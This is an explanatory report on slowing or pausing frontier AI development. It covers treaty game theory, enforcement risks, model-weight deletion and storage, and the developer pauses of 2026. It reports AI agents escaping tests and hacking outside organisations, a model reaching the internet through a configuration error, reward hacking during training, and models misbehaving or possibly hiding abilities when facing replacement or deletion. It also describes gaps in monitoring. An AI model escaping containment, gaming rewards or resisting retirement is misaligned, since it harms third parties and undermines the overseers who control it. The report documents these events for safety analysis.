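1. **Temptation.** Each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from a mutual race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. These payoffs make the situation a prisoner's dilemma.
2. **Deterrence.** If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. A 32% chance of this is enough to deter cheating, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5, the same as complying.
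3. **Cost.** The less time inspectors have, the more intensively they must look to reach 32%. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating (2.5 − 1.0) and won't pay more than that for inspections.

At the cost Gan assumes, the countries are no longer willing to pay for inspections once the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Each row below changes one assumption.

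| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The countries are equal, and cheating pays only if it gains what now takes a year | 12.4 |

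The AI Futures Project's plan includes a pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, which is much longer than any of these periods. That doesn't show the plan would fail, because nobody knows the real payoffs or what inspections would cost. Gan's payoffs also understate the catastrophe risks in Gan's own scenario. When Gan used those risks instead, an agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so deadly that a country which caught the other cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter cheating.

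The result also depends on cheating being worthwhile. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly overtakes a paused leader still loses the race once the leader restarts, so it gains only if it can use a temporary lead. If the countries are really in a stag hunt, they gain less by cheating than by complying, and the agreement would not break down for this reason. If cheating is worthwhile, negotiators could plan for stricter inspections as chips accumulate. They could also limit the chips themselves, since catch-up time shrinks in Gan's equations only because the follower's research capacity keeps growing.

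Limiting chips wouldn't stop better methods from making each chip more useful. Carlsmith calculates that if methods kept improving at the recent rate, a secret project with 10% of a paused leader's computing power could match the leader in a little over two years. A project with 1% would need about four and a half years. He thinks a large coalition could still be fairly confident, at least for a few years, that nobody was building world-ending AI, but he doubts that a pause of decades could be enforced. Scher and colleagues expect a pact between the United States and China alone to last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. These problems limit how long an international pause can last, but they are a poor reason not to try a short one.

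### Concentrated power and secret work

A company that pauses by itself gives nobody new powers. A national regulator does gain power over companies, but it doesn't have to control the technology. Carlsmith compares such a regulator to the American aviation authority, which certifies aircraft without building any. He is much more worried about international enforcement, his main reason for thinking restraint could do more harm than good.

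Rival countries have no neutral regulator they both trust. An international body would need to see how a developer made a new American model before approving it, and the US government would expect some inspectors to pass the methods to China. Banning all development would avoid this problem but leave no way to approve a safe model. The countries could also share their secrets, merge their work into one project, or let a dominant country impose rules on the rest. A single project or a dominant country would leave the most powerful technology in very few hands.

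Effective enforcement might also require a lot of surveillance. A small team working on better methods is much harder to find than a large data centre. The Soviet Union was able to run a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty banning them, because the treaty had no effective inspections. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to make us highly confident that nobody was doing secret AI research would itself be frightening.

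Bostrom also worries that if a government pauses AI development but exempts national security, the work may move from companies into the armed forces. He expects this to bring more emphasis on weapons, less public oversight, a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup and perhaps less competent safety research. An international ban with good inspections could avoid such exemptions, but it might become permanent, or the body enforcing it might become the start of a global dictatorship. If enforcement is loose, development continues in the countries least willing to cooperate.

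Barnett and Scher reply that every safe path to superintelligence they know of involves some coordinated control, and that control under a treaty with equal duties for all is less dangerous than control by one country. Carlsmith suggests expiry dates and several independent oversight bodies. He also points out that an unrestrained race can concentrate power too, in whichever company or government wins it.

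These safeguards have not been put into practice. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an executive council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly, but two governments would then decide what everyone else may build. The danger from enforcement is a serious objection to a long international halt, but it matters less for a national slowdown, provided the rules also cover military projects.

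### Pauses that discredit later ones

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause can misfire, and several are political. If the pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. People who call for a pause may lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows. Hasty regulation can produce paperwork that takes time away from real safety work. A campaign for a pause may radicalise some of its supporters, and AI companies may unite against it and cut their safety researchers' funding and influence.

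A pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to someone who has decided to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, another short delay seems sensible. Competition would usually end this, so he sees the greatest danger where one actor or an international body controls the timing. Carlsmith makes a related criticism of campaigners who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety or near-universal agreement, because such a standard ignores the downsides of further delay.

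Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. The 2023 open letter is one test of whether a failed call to slow down discredits the idea. The leading developers ignored the letter and no catastrophe followed, but three years later OpenAI's chief executive said that developers might have to pace AI development, so the letter's failure didn't discredit the idea for long. This is only one case, and Bostrom acknowledges that a failed call can do some good, for instance by increasing funding for safety research.

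The political risk is smallest for one company, which can pause for a few weeks, explain what it was looking for and resume. It is larger for a government that stops an entire industry, and largest for an international halt, which takes years to negotiate and would be hard to repeat after a false alarm. Barnett and Scher propose preparing for a halt by building an "off switch", the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments would agree in advance on what should trigger it, and it could have several levels so that they could respond to a weak warning without shutting everything down.

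### MIRI's case for a halt

MIRI's researchers accept many of these objections and still want a halt. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It allows clusters of more than 16 high-end chips (about $500,000 worth) only in monitored facilities, and also restricts research into better methods. They admit that the agreement would give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets during inspections, forgo some of AI's benefits and create some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think racing is worse.

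Barnett and Scher compare a halt with three alternatives. In a national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and takes control of AI worldwide. Light regulation leaves companies in charge. Under mutual sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to attack rival projects.

| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
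| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| National project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they apply to a halt that works. Barnett and Scher call a halt difficult to implement and not a complete strategy. A halt that half the world ignored would deserve worse ratings. The low rating for war is especially doubtful if cooperation breaks down, because Carlsmith expects that the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres may be needed to make countries comply.

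MIRI's conclusion follows readily from its view that extinction is the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. If that is right, even a large risk of tyranny or a badly run pause is the smaller danger. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction would also be unacceptable, since nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely. But at 10%, the harms of a halt matter much more. If a halt removed all of that risk but created a 5% chance of permanent global tyranny, it would have only half the benefit for someone who considered such tyranny as bad as extinction.

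Carlsmith supports serious work towards an international agreement and thinks that even a few extra years would be valuable, but he accepts that some kinds of restraint could do more harm than good. He also rejects some advocates' view that people should give up technical safety research and concentrate on a ban. If countries can sustain a halt for only a few years, they will need that research when it ends.

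## When would deleting a model be better than guarding it?

A developer that has trained a model it can't protect has to guard the weights better, lock them away or delete them. Deletion is the best choice only if thieves could break into the most secure storage available and couldn't soon get an equally dangerous model some other way. Few thieves fit that description, so the developer will usually do better to take the model out of service and lock away an encrypted copy, unless a theft would be so catastrophic that even a tiny chance of it is too much.

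### Anthropic's deletion clause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, committed the company to consider deleting a model that became too dangerous during training (Anthropic, 2023). The company would test a model each time its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, rose fourfold. It designed the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the dangerous level, so a model that narrowly passed one test should reach at most two-thirds of that level before the next. If a model reached the dangerous level anyway, staff had to lock down the weights immediately. Executives would then decide "whether the level of danger merits deletion of the weights".

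By May 2025 the rule was firmer. Version 2.2 of the policy covered models that needed ASL-3, Anthropic's stricter security standard, before the company could provide it. Anthropic would first look for an equally protective temporary measure, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If it couldn't find one, it wrote, "we will delete model weights". It expected to do this only rarely.

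Anthropic planned a milder response if the weights were secure but customers could misuse the model. It would withdraw the model until the safeguards were good enough. Withdrawal is not enough when the weights are not secure, because a thief could still steal them after customers lose access.

The deletion clause was narrower than it sounds. ASL-3 security didn't cover targeted attacks by states, so Anthropic could keep a model that a foreign intelligence service was able to steal. Like its competitors, Anthropic could also relax its standards if a rival was less careful. Its chief executive and one other officer decided whether a temporary measure was good enough, though they had to share their plan with the board. Executives may be slow to conclude that they must delete an expensive model.

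Anthropic dropped the clause from version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, and didn't mention the removal in the list of changes. The clause was also missing from July's version 3.4. The company can still delete a model but no longer promises to. Its public log of policy updates and some lapses under the policy mentions no model deletion up to May 2026.

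### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a model removes the file that thieves want, but not copies they have already taken, which the developer may not know about. It may also miss some of the developer's own copies. A model in service runs on many machines, some of which may belong to cloud companies, and training leaves behind saved earlier versions, the last of them nearly as capable as the finished model.

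Encryption makes complete deletion easier. If the developer encrypts every stored copy, destroying the keys makes them all useless, including any that a thief took in encrypted form. This doesn't work if the thief took the weights from a machine that had already decrypted them to run the model.

Deleting a model would not erase the training method, because researchers would remember the main ideas even if the developer deleted the training code too. A rival might also build an equally capable model without stealing anything.

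Deletion is better than storage against only some thieves. Encrypted weights in an offline vault are probably safe from criminals. A major power might get into the vault, but one that is only months behind could soon train a similar model anyway. Deletion helps most against a state with excellent hackers and few chips, or against someone who can force the developer to hand over the keys.

Deletion also has to come with a pause in training, because a developer that immediately trained a similar model would pay for training twice and still have the same problem. Version 2.2 therefore barred Anthropic from training any model of equal or greater capability until it had put ASL-3 security in place. A developer that paused before the first training run would be just as well protected and would not have spent money on a model it then deleted.

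### What deletion costs

A deleted model would cost less to replace later. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed every eight months, an equally capable model would need an eighth as much after two years. Replacing a model that cost $1 billion to train would then cost about $125 million, if chip prices stayed the same and computing power made up the whole bill. The developer might also keep an earlier version that passed its tests. If it tested the model at every fourfold increase in computing power, going back to the last version that passed would lose three-quarters of the training.

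Withdrawing a model from service causes most of the lost revenue. A model locked in storage earns no more than a deleted one, so deleting it loses only what it could have earned if it returned to service.

The loss to safety research may be harder to make up. A model dangerous enough to delete may be the best available evidence of how dangerous models behave, and researchers can't run new experiments on it after it is deleted. A retrained model would be similar but might not have the same faults. Anthropic's first policy called for a detailed investigation whenever a model crossed the policy's threshold, which would be much harder without the model. The developer could keep test results and the model's written outputs. Recordings of the model's internal workings would be more useful, but they could help a thief reconstruct the weights.

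Researchers could do the most important experiments in an isolated facility before the developer deletes the model. The longer they take, the more evidence they can gather, but thieves also have more time to steal the model.

### From fewer copies to deletion

A developer has several milder measures to try before deletion. Each one is worth adding if

(r₁ − r₂) × D > C

where r₁ is the chance of theft without the measure, r₂ is the chance with it, D is the damage a theft would do beyond what the thieves could do anyway, and C is the cost of the measure.

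The mildest measure is to keep fewer copies. If ten sites each have an independent 3% chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 26%. With three sites it is 9%. Removing unused copies is almost always worthwhile, but removing copies that serve customers is harder because the remaining data centres have to handle the demand.

Once there are few copies, the easiest way to steal one may be through the staff who can reach them, so restricting their access becomes worthwhile even though it slows their work. In its October 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic wanted researchers to use tools that don't expose the weights. Anyone who needed the weights themselves would have to give a reason, use a physical security key and get a colleague's approval, and their access would be temporary. It also planned to plant fake weights to catch intruders.

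The developer can then encrypt the copies that aren't in service, store them offline and divide the key. For example, five people might each hold a share of the key, and any three shares would unlock the weights. If thieves have an independent 10% chance of getting each share, they have a 0.9% chance of getting at least three. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing a share, the developer has a 0.1% chance of losing the model. Requiring all five shares would reduce the thieves' chance to 0.001%, but the developer would have a 23% chance of accidentally deleting the model. Offline storage is worthwhile for any copy that the developer rarely needs.

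Withdrawing a model from service lets the developer remove the working copies, which can't be kept offline. This is worth the lost revenue and the loss to customers when those copies account for most of the remaining danger. If the developer still has a copy stored offline, deleting it too is worthwhile only if the danger of its theft outweighs the value of being able to study the model or use it again.

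### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer finds its new model would be extremely useful to criminal hackers, and the developer needs a year to build adequate defences. A theft during that year would let the thieves do $30 billion more damage than they could without the model. The figures are invented, and each row assumes the developer has already taken the measures above it.

| Measure | Chance of theft during the year | Expected damage avoided by this measure | Cost of this measure |
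| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present practice | 40% | None | None |
| Fewer copies | 30% | $3 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Fewer people with access | 20% | $3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Offline storage of spare copies | 15% | $1.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Withdrawal from service | 2% | $3.9 billion | $2 billion |
| Deletion | 0% | $0.6 billion | $1 billion |

The developer should withdraw the model, keep it in the vault for a year and then bring it back. Deleting it would cost $0.4 billion more than it would save.

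The answer changes with the assumptions:

- If a free model of the same strength will appear in six months, a theft might do only half as much extra damage. Withdrawal would then avoid $1.95 billion of damage at a cost of $2 billion, so the developer should probably leave the model in service. The same is true if there is an even chance that the thieves already have a copy.
- If a theft would do more than $50 billion of damage, deletion is better than storage. At $1 trillion, storage is better only if the chance of theft from the vault is below 0.1%.
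- If the vault is poor and the chance of theft from it is 10%, withdrawal alone avoids $1.5 billion of damage and isn't worth $2 billion. But withdrawal and deletion together avoid $4.5 billion at a cost of $3 billion. A developer that considered only one measure at a time would stop too early.

In an emergency, a developer may not have time to set up a vault. If intruders are already copying the weights, or soldiers are about to seize the data centre, the developer may have to wipe the machines at once. It can do this without losing the model if it has already stored an encrypted copy elsewhere, which is a good reason to prepare offline storage before training a dangerous model. Soldiers might still get that copy by threatening the key-holders, so it helps if some key-holders live in other countries.

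### The promise to keep retired models

In November 2025, while the deletion clause was still in force, Anthropic promised to keep model weights for at least as long as the company exists. Häggström's *On model weight preservation* quotes the promise, which covers every publicly released model and every model that Anthropic uses significantly in-house from then on.

One reason to preserve a model is safety. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that some Claude models were motivated to misbehave in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also mentions users who value particular models, the limits that retirement puts on research, and the possible welfare of the models themselves. Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was the first model to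 go through the full retirement process. Anthropic also asks models for their views on being retired in "retirement interviews".

The safety reason counts against deletion too. If a model can misbehave because it expects to be replaced, it might also misbehave because it expects to be deleted. A model that learned its developer deletes the most dangerous models might hide its abilities during tests or try to copy itself elsewhere. Promising to store the model might reduce that danger, but evidence that models misbehave when threatened with replacement doesn't show how much the promise would help. If a model has interests that matter, its welfare is another reason to prefer storage, because people could run it again later but couldn't undo a deletion.

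For about 16 weeks, until version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had promised both to preserve its models and to delete any that it couldn't protect. These promises usually don't conflict when a model proves too dangerous during training, because the promise to preserve doesn't cover models that haven't been released or used much. They would conflict if a released model turned out to be more dangerous than Anthropic had thought. Since February 2026, only the promise to preserve remains.

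Preserving an ordinary retired model creates little risk of harmful theft. Opus 3 was almost two years old when Anthropic retired it, and free models typically catch up with the best closed ones within months. Storage is also cheap; the large expense is keeping a model available to the public.

The promise is harder to defend for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because such a model stays dangerous for much longer. Even a 0.5% annual chance of theft from storage would add up to about 10% over 20 years. In the online discussion of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the promise, one reader suggested restarting old models occasionally to satisfy their wish for self-preservation. For a dangerous model, each restart would mean taking the weights out of the vault and decrypting them. Anthropic could make an exception for models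 whose theft would be catastrophic and still keep the promise for nearly all the others.

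## Have developers slowed down for these reasons?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work several times in 2026, usually for a few weeks. Most of the stoppages began after the companies' own models escaped from tests or broke into other organisations' computers. Anthropic delayed one training run from November to January, partly for fear of theft. No developer stopped for close to the year or more proposed in the strongest versions of the arguments about theft and safety.

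### What the companies had promised

The companies had published rules about when they would stop. Most of these rules are if-then commitments, which tie a precaution to a capability. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example in which a model crosses a tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that keep even a determined user from getting such advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to reach them. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep it, which probably means pausing before a model crosses the tripwire.

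Such a rule is appealing partly because people who disagree about the danger can all accept it. Someone who thinks dangerous models are decades away expects the rule to require little more than some testing.

It is hard to tell whether a model is near the tripwire. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make a weapon, give half of them the model, and compare the results. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test probably can't do the hard task, but passing doesn't show that it can. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the precaution starts when tests suggest the tripwire is close. A wider buffer is safer, but it makes a company stop more often for models that would have been harmless.

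By September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had announced they would write one. The three frameworks differed in how firmly they tied capabilities to precautions.

| Developer (2024 wording) | Trigger | Required protection | If the protection isn't ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Capabilities that call for its ASL-3 standard | Criminals unlikely to steal the weights, states able to do so only at significant expense, strong measures against misuse | Pause release and development as needed |
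| OpenAI | A "High" or "Critical" rating in any of four areas | Protected weights from "High" upwards | No release at "High", no further development at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" | Chosen case by case from a list | Put release or development on hold, or add other measures such as more precise tests |

OpenAI originally rated its models after accounting for safeguards, so better safeguards could lower a model's rating back below the threshold. It simplified the scheme in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model rated "High" now needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. In both versions, OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are good enough to continue.

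### Anthropic's version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its firm promise to pause when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Under the old policy, the company would stop if it couldn't provide the protection a model needed. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published plans for improving safety, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports about the dangers of the company's models. Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a company stopping alone would lose ground to less careful ones.

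The new condition will rarely require a delay. Leads among American companies have been a few months at most, and a company three months ahead could argue either way about whether its lead is significant. The old promise was also fragile, because keeping it might have meant stopping for years while rivals carried on, which would give a company a strong reason to rewrite it. Anthropic did delay its next model later in the year, although the new wording did not clearly require it to.

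### What the law requires

Two laws in force require some security for powerful models, but neither sets a capability at which training must stop.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their hardware against attack. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026 and can tell a developer to restrict a model's sale in the EU or withdraw it. That would reduce the developer's revenue but wouldn't stop it from training a successor.

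Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. Each company chooses its own standard, so if its framework doesn't promise a pause, it can continue development without breaking the law.

Anthropic and several other companies also signed an agreement with President Donald Trump to police themselves, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Because the agreement is voluntary, the stoppages of 2026 were the companies' own decisions, though lawmakers and the press were watching closely.

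### The slowdowns of 2026

Several of the stoppages affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Developers call each set of tasks and tools an environment. RL comes after pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

| Date | Developer | What stopped | Stated reason | Duration | Done meanwhile |
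| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | Flawed tasks rewarded cheating, and staff couldn't fix them fast enough | About a month | Rebuilt the system and its review process |
| July to August | OpenAI | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks, but until August 28 for the largest run | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring |
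| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, higher-risk RL environments | Its models had broken into three organisations | Several weeks for the environments | Software to block escapes, rules for outside testers |
| From August 7 | OpenAI | Astra work below new security requirements | It couldn't rule out a "Critical" rating for hacking | Varied by project | Moved projects to safer systems, safety research first |
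| September 20 | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | 11 days | Cut off internet access, had agents attack the defences |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Open-ended when announced | Not disclosed |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, general release of some new ones | Higher standards of security and alignment | At least six weeks for pretraining | Moved staff to safety, built systems to protect weights |

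Only the stop on August 7 worked as an if-then commitment should. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after running its own tests on Astra, OpenAI could not rule out the highest rating for hacking and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Karnofsky's buffer is meant to make companies act on this kind of suspicion. More than three weeks later, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

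Astra played no part in the July attack on Hugging Face. The models that did were rated below the threshold for special safeguards, so the same framework required none while OpenAI was developing and testing them. OpenAI has since decided to rewrite the framework to cover training as well as release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Escapes by the developers' own agents

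In the summer's incidents at several companies, a developer or an outside firm was testing a model's hacking ability with its usual safeguards off, and the model reached real systems beyond the test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. After an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that Gemini had got into three companies in May. The list mentions no pause by Google or Meta in response.

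OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Then it reviewed each project to decide which could safely resume. The two-week pause in RL was in addition to these steps. Fortune reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest run stayed on hold.

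OpenAI used the time to build a multi-stage monitoring system. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If it looks like a breach of a critical boundary, staff must stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after the system first detects a problem, which is a long time for software that can attack a server.

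OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. Twenty-three days later, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This second failure is good evidence that the summer pause was too short to make the training systems secure, or that OpenAI worked on the wrong weaknesses during it.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a new approach in which models train in an offline copy of the world and the company's strongest models try to break out of it. The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that, in tests, the agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1. It made the fairly modest claim that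 it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

Outsiders had little chance to check OpenAI's security overhaul. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, had reviewed the company's internal safeguards earlier in the year. They found one flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

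Anthropic's case was different because its models did not need to break out. An outside tester had told them they had no internet access but had left it on by mistake. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models. The models seem to have explained away evidence that they were attacking real systems, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

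Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test. It now has software that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task look for ways round it.

These pauses are more like grounding an aircraft after an accident than waiting for safety research to catch up. The developer finds the fault, fixes it and resumes work at its old speed. Such pauses are easy to justify because few people would defend running a model that is attacking strangers, and they give little evidence of whether a company would stop for a danger that hadn't yet appeared.

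### Unmet alignment standards

Anthropic's freeze in April came closer to that. The company had been adding RL environments faster than it could check them, and some let models earn rewards by cheating instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In February, Anthropic had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun leaving notes for a "reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The company had also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in some runs, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

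Anthropic froze its production environments for about a month while teams repaired them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

A later experiment suggests the work was worthwhile. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model without that training behaved much less badly in the hacking simulations, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

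The comparison exaggerates what the freeze achieved, because every environment in the experiment was open to cheating, whereas about one in ten production environments had a serious problem. Still, it gives some support to a premise on which the safety argument depends, that developers can use a few weeks to remove a cause of dangerous behaviour. The freeze also left some flawed environments in place. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic suspects that the remaining flawed environments contributed to the July incidents.

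OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company holding back a finished product because of how it behaved. Its researchers had raised concerns, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI found the problem before release, as testing should, but testing can't always do so. In September Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as its July incidents revealed. A company may therefore release a model that passes its checks but falls short of its standard.

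### Delays to prevent theft

In early April Anthropic had also begun its largest effort of the year against theft and other attacks. Its security team judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Claude Mythos was now capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using far more autonomous agents than the old controls could handle. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left pretraining and RL for a time, and product teams stopped working on most new features. The company gave fewer people and programs standing access to the weights, and it blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

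That slowed the company without stopping a training run, but the delay announced in November did stop one. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Amodei wanted time to strengthen security and improve alignment, and that no particular incident lay behind the decision. But Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to better protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches quotes the prospectus in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post.

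If the two documents describe the same delay, as the blog assumes, this is the closest any leading developer has publicly come to acting on the argument from theft. Anthropic was about to make a model that it didn't think it could guard well enough, and it waited. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capability to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

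Six weeks is far too short to build SL5 protection from scratch, but it could be enough to complete a security programme that started in April, or to reach a lower level. A short pause near the end of a long programme is the easiest kind to justify when the risk of theft is weighed against the loss of lead. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

Nobody outside Anthropic can see how much has stopped. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider knew the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Tech Trenches still believes that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Smaller-scale research continued, so Anthropic will lose less than six weeks of progress.

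### The campaign to pace the frontier

In August, many people in the industry signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for more coordination on the speed of AI development. The signatories included many Anthropic employees and some of the company's senior leaders. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the letter's account of how to use the extra time fine but incomplete and a little vague. His own list included better interpretability, independent auditors with plenty of practice, and a large effort to automate alignment research.

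Anthropic then distinguished pacing within a company from pacing across the field. Pacing within a company means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. Pacing across the field requires a verifiable arrangement that stops competitors from lowering their standards to get ahead of each other. Everything in the table above is pacing within a company.

By September, Sam Altman had told OpenAI staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

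The next day Amodei published an essay with a similar message, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that spending more on safety was no longer enough and that capability had to improve more slowly so that efforts to prevent risks could keep up. One of his two main reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman promised to match that commitment.

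Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he cited Meta's own delay of a model and implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Letting each company set its own pace works if every developer is careful on its own and the danger from each model falls mainly on the company that built it. Neither condition held in the summer's incidents, which harmed other organisations.

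The US president ruled out putting brakes on American AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). His agreement with the companies covers internal controls and outside auditors, so he accepts some checks, provided they don't slow development. Fear of losing a race with China is a much weaker reason to oppose a delay of a few weeks than a long national halt, especially if developers use part of that time to protect model weights from Chinese spies.

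Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but noted that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei had compared independent evaluators to bank regulators. Karpf replied that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that a company has broken a voluntary promise can do little more than publish the fact.

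### The November proposals

Amodei moved closer to that criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He now called for a federal law, because voluntary measures would never bind everyone. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could block a release. The law would also stop companies from training or deploying models that had crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, making an if-then commitment a legal duty.

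He still rejected a full pause as impossible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

Amodei's most specific idea is a waiting period before developers use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic will wait 14 days, during which only alignment, security and other safety researchers may use the model for their work. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports on a METR study from that November, which found that AI's help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, so the process he wants to slow is already under way.

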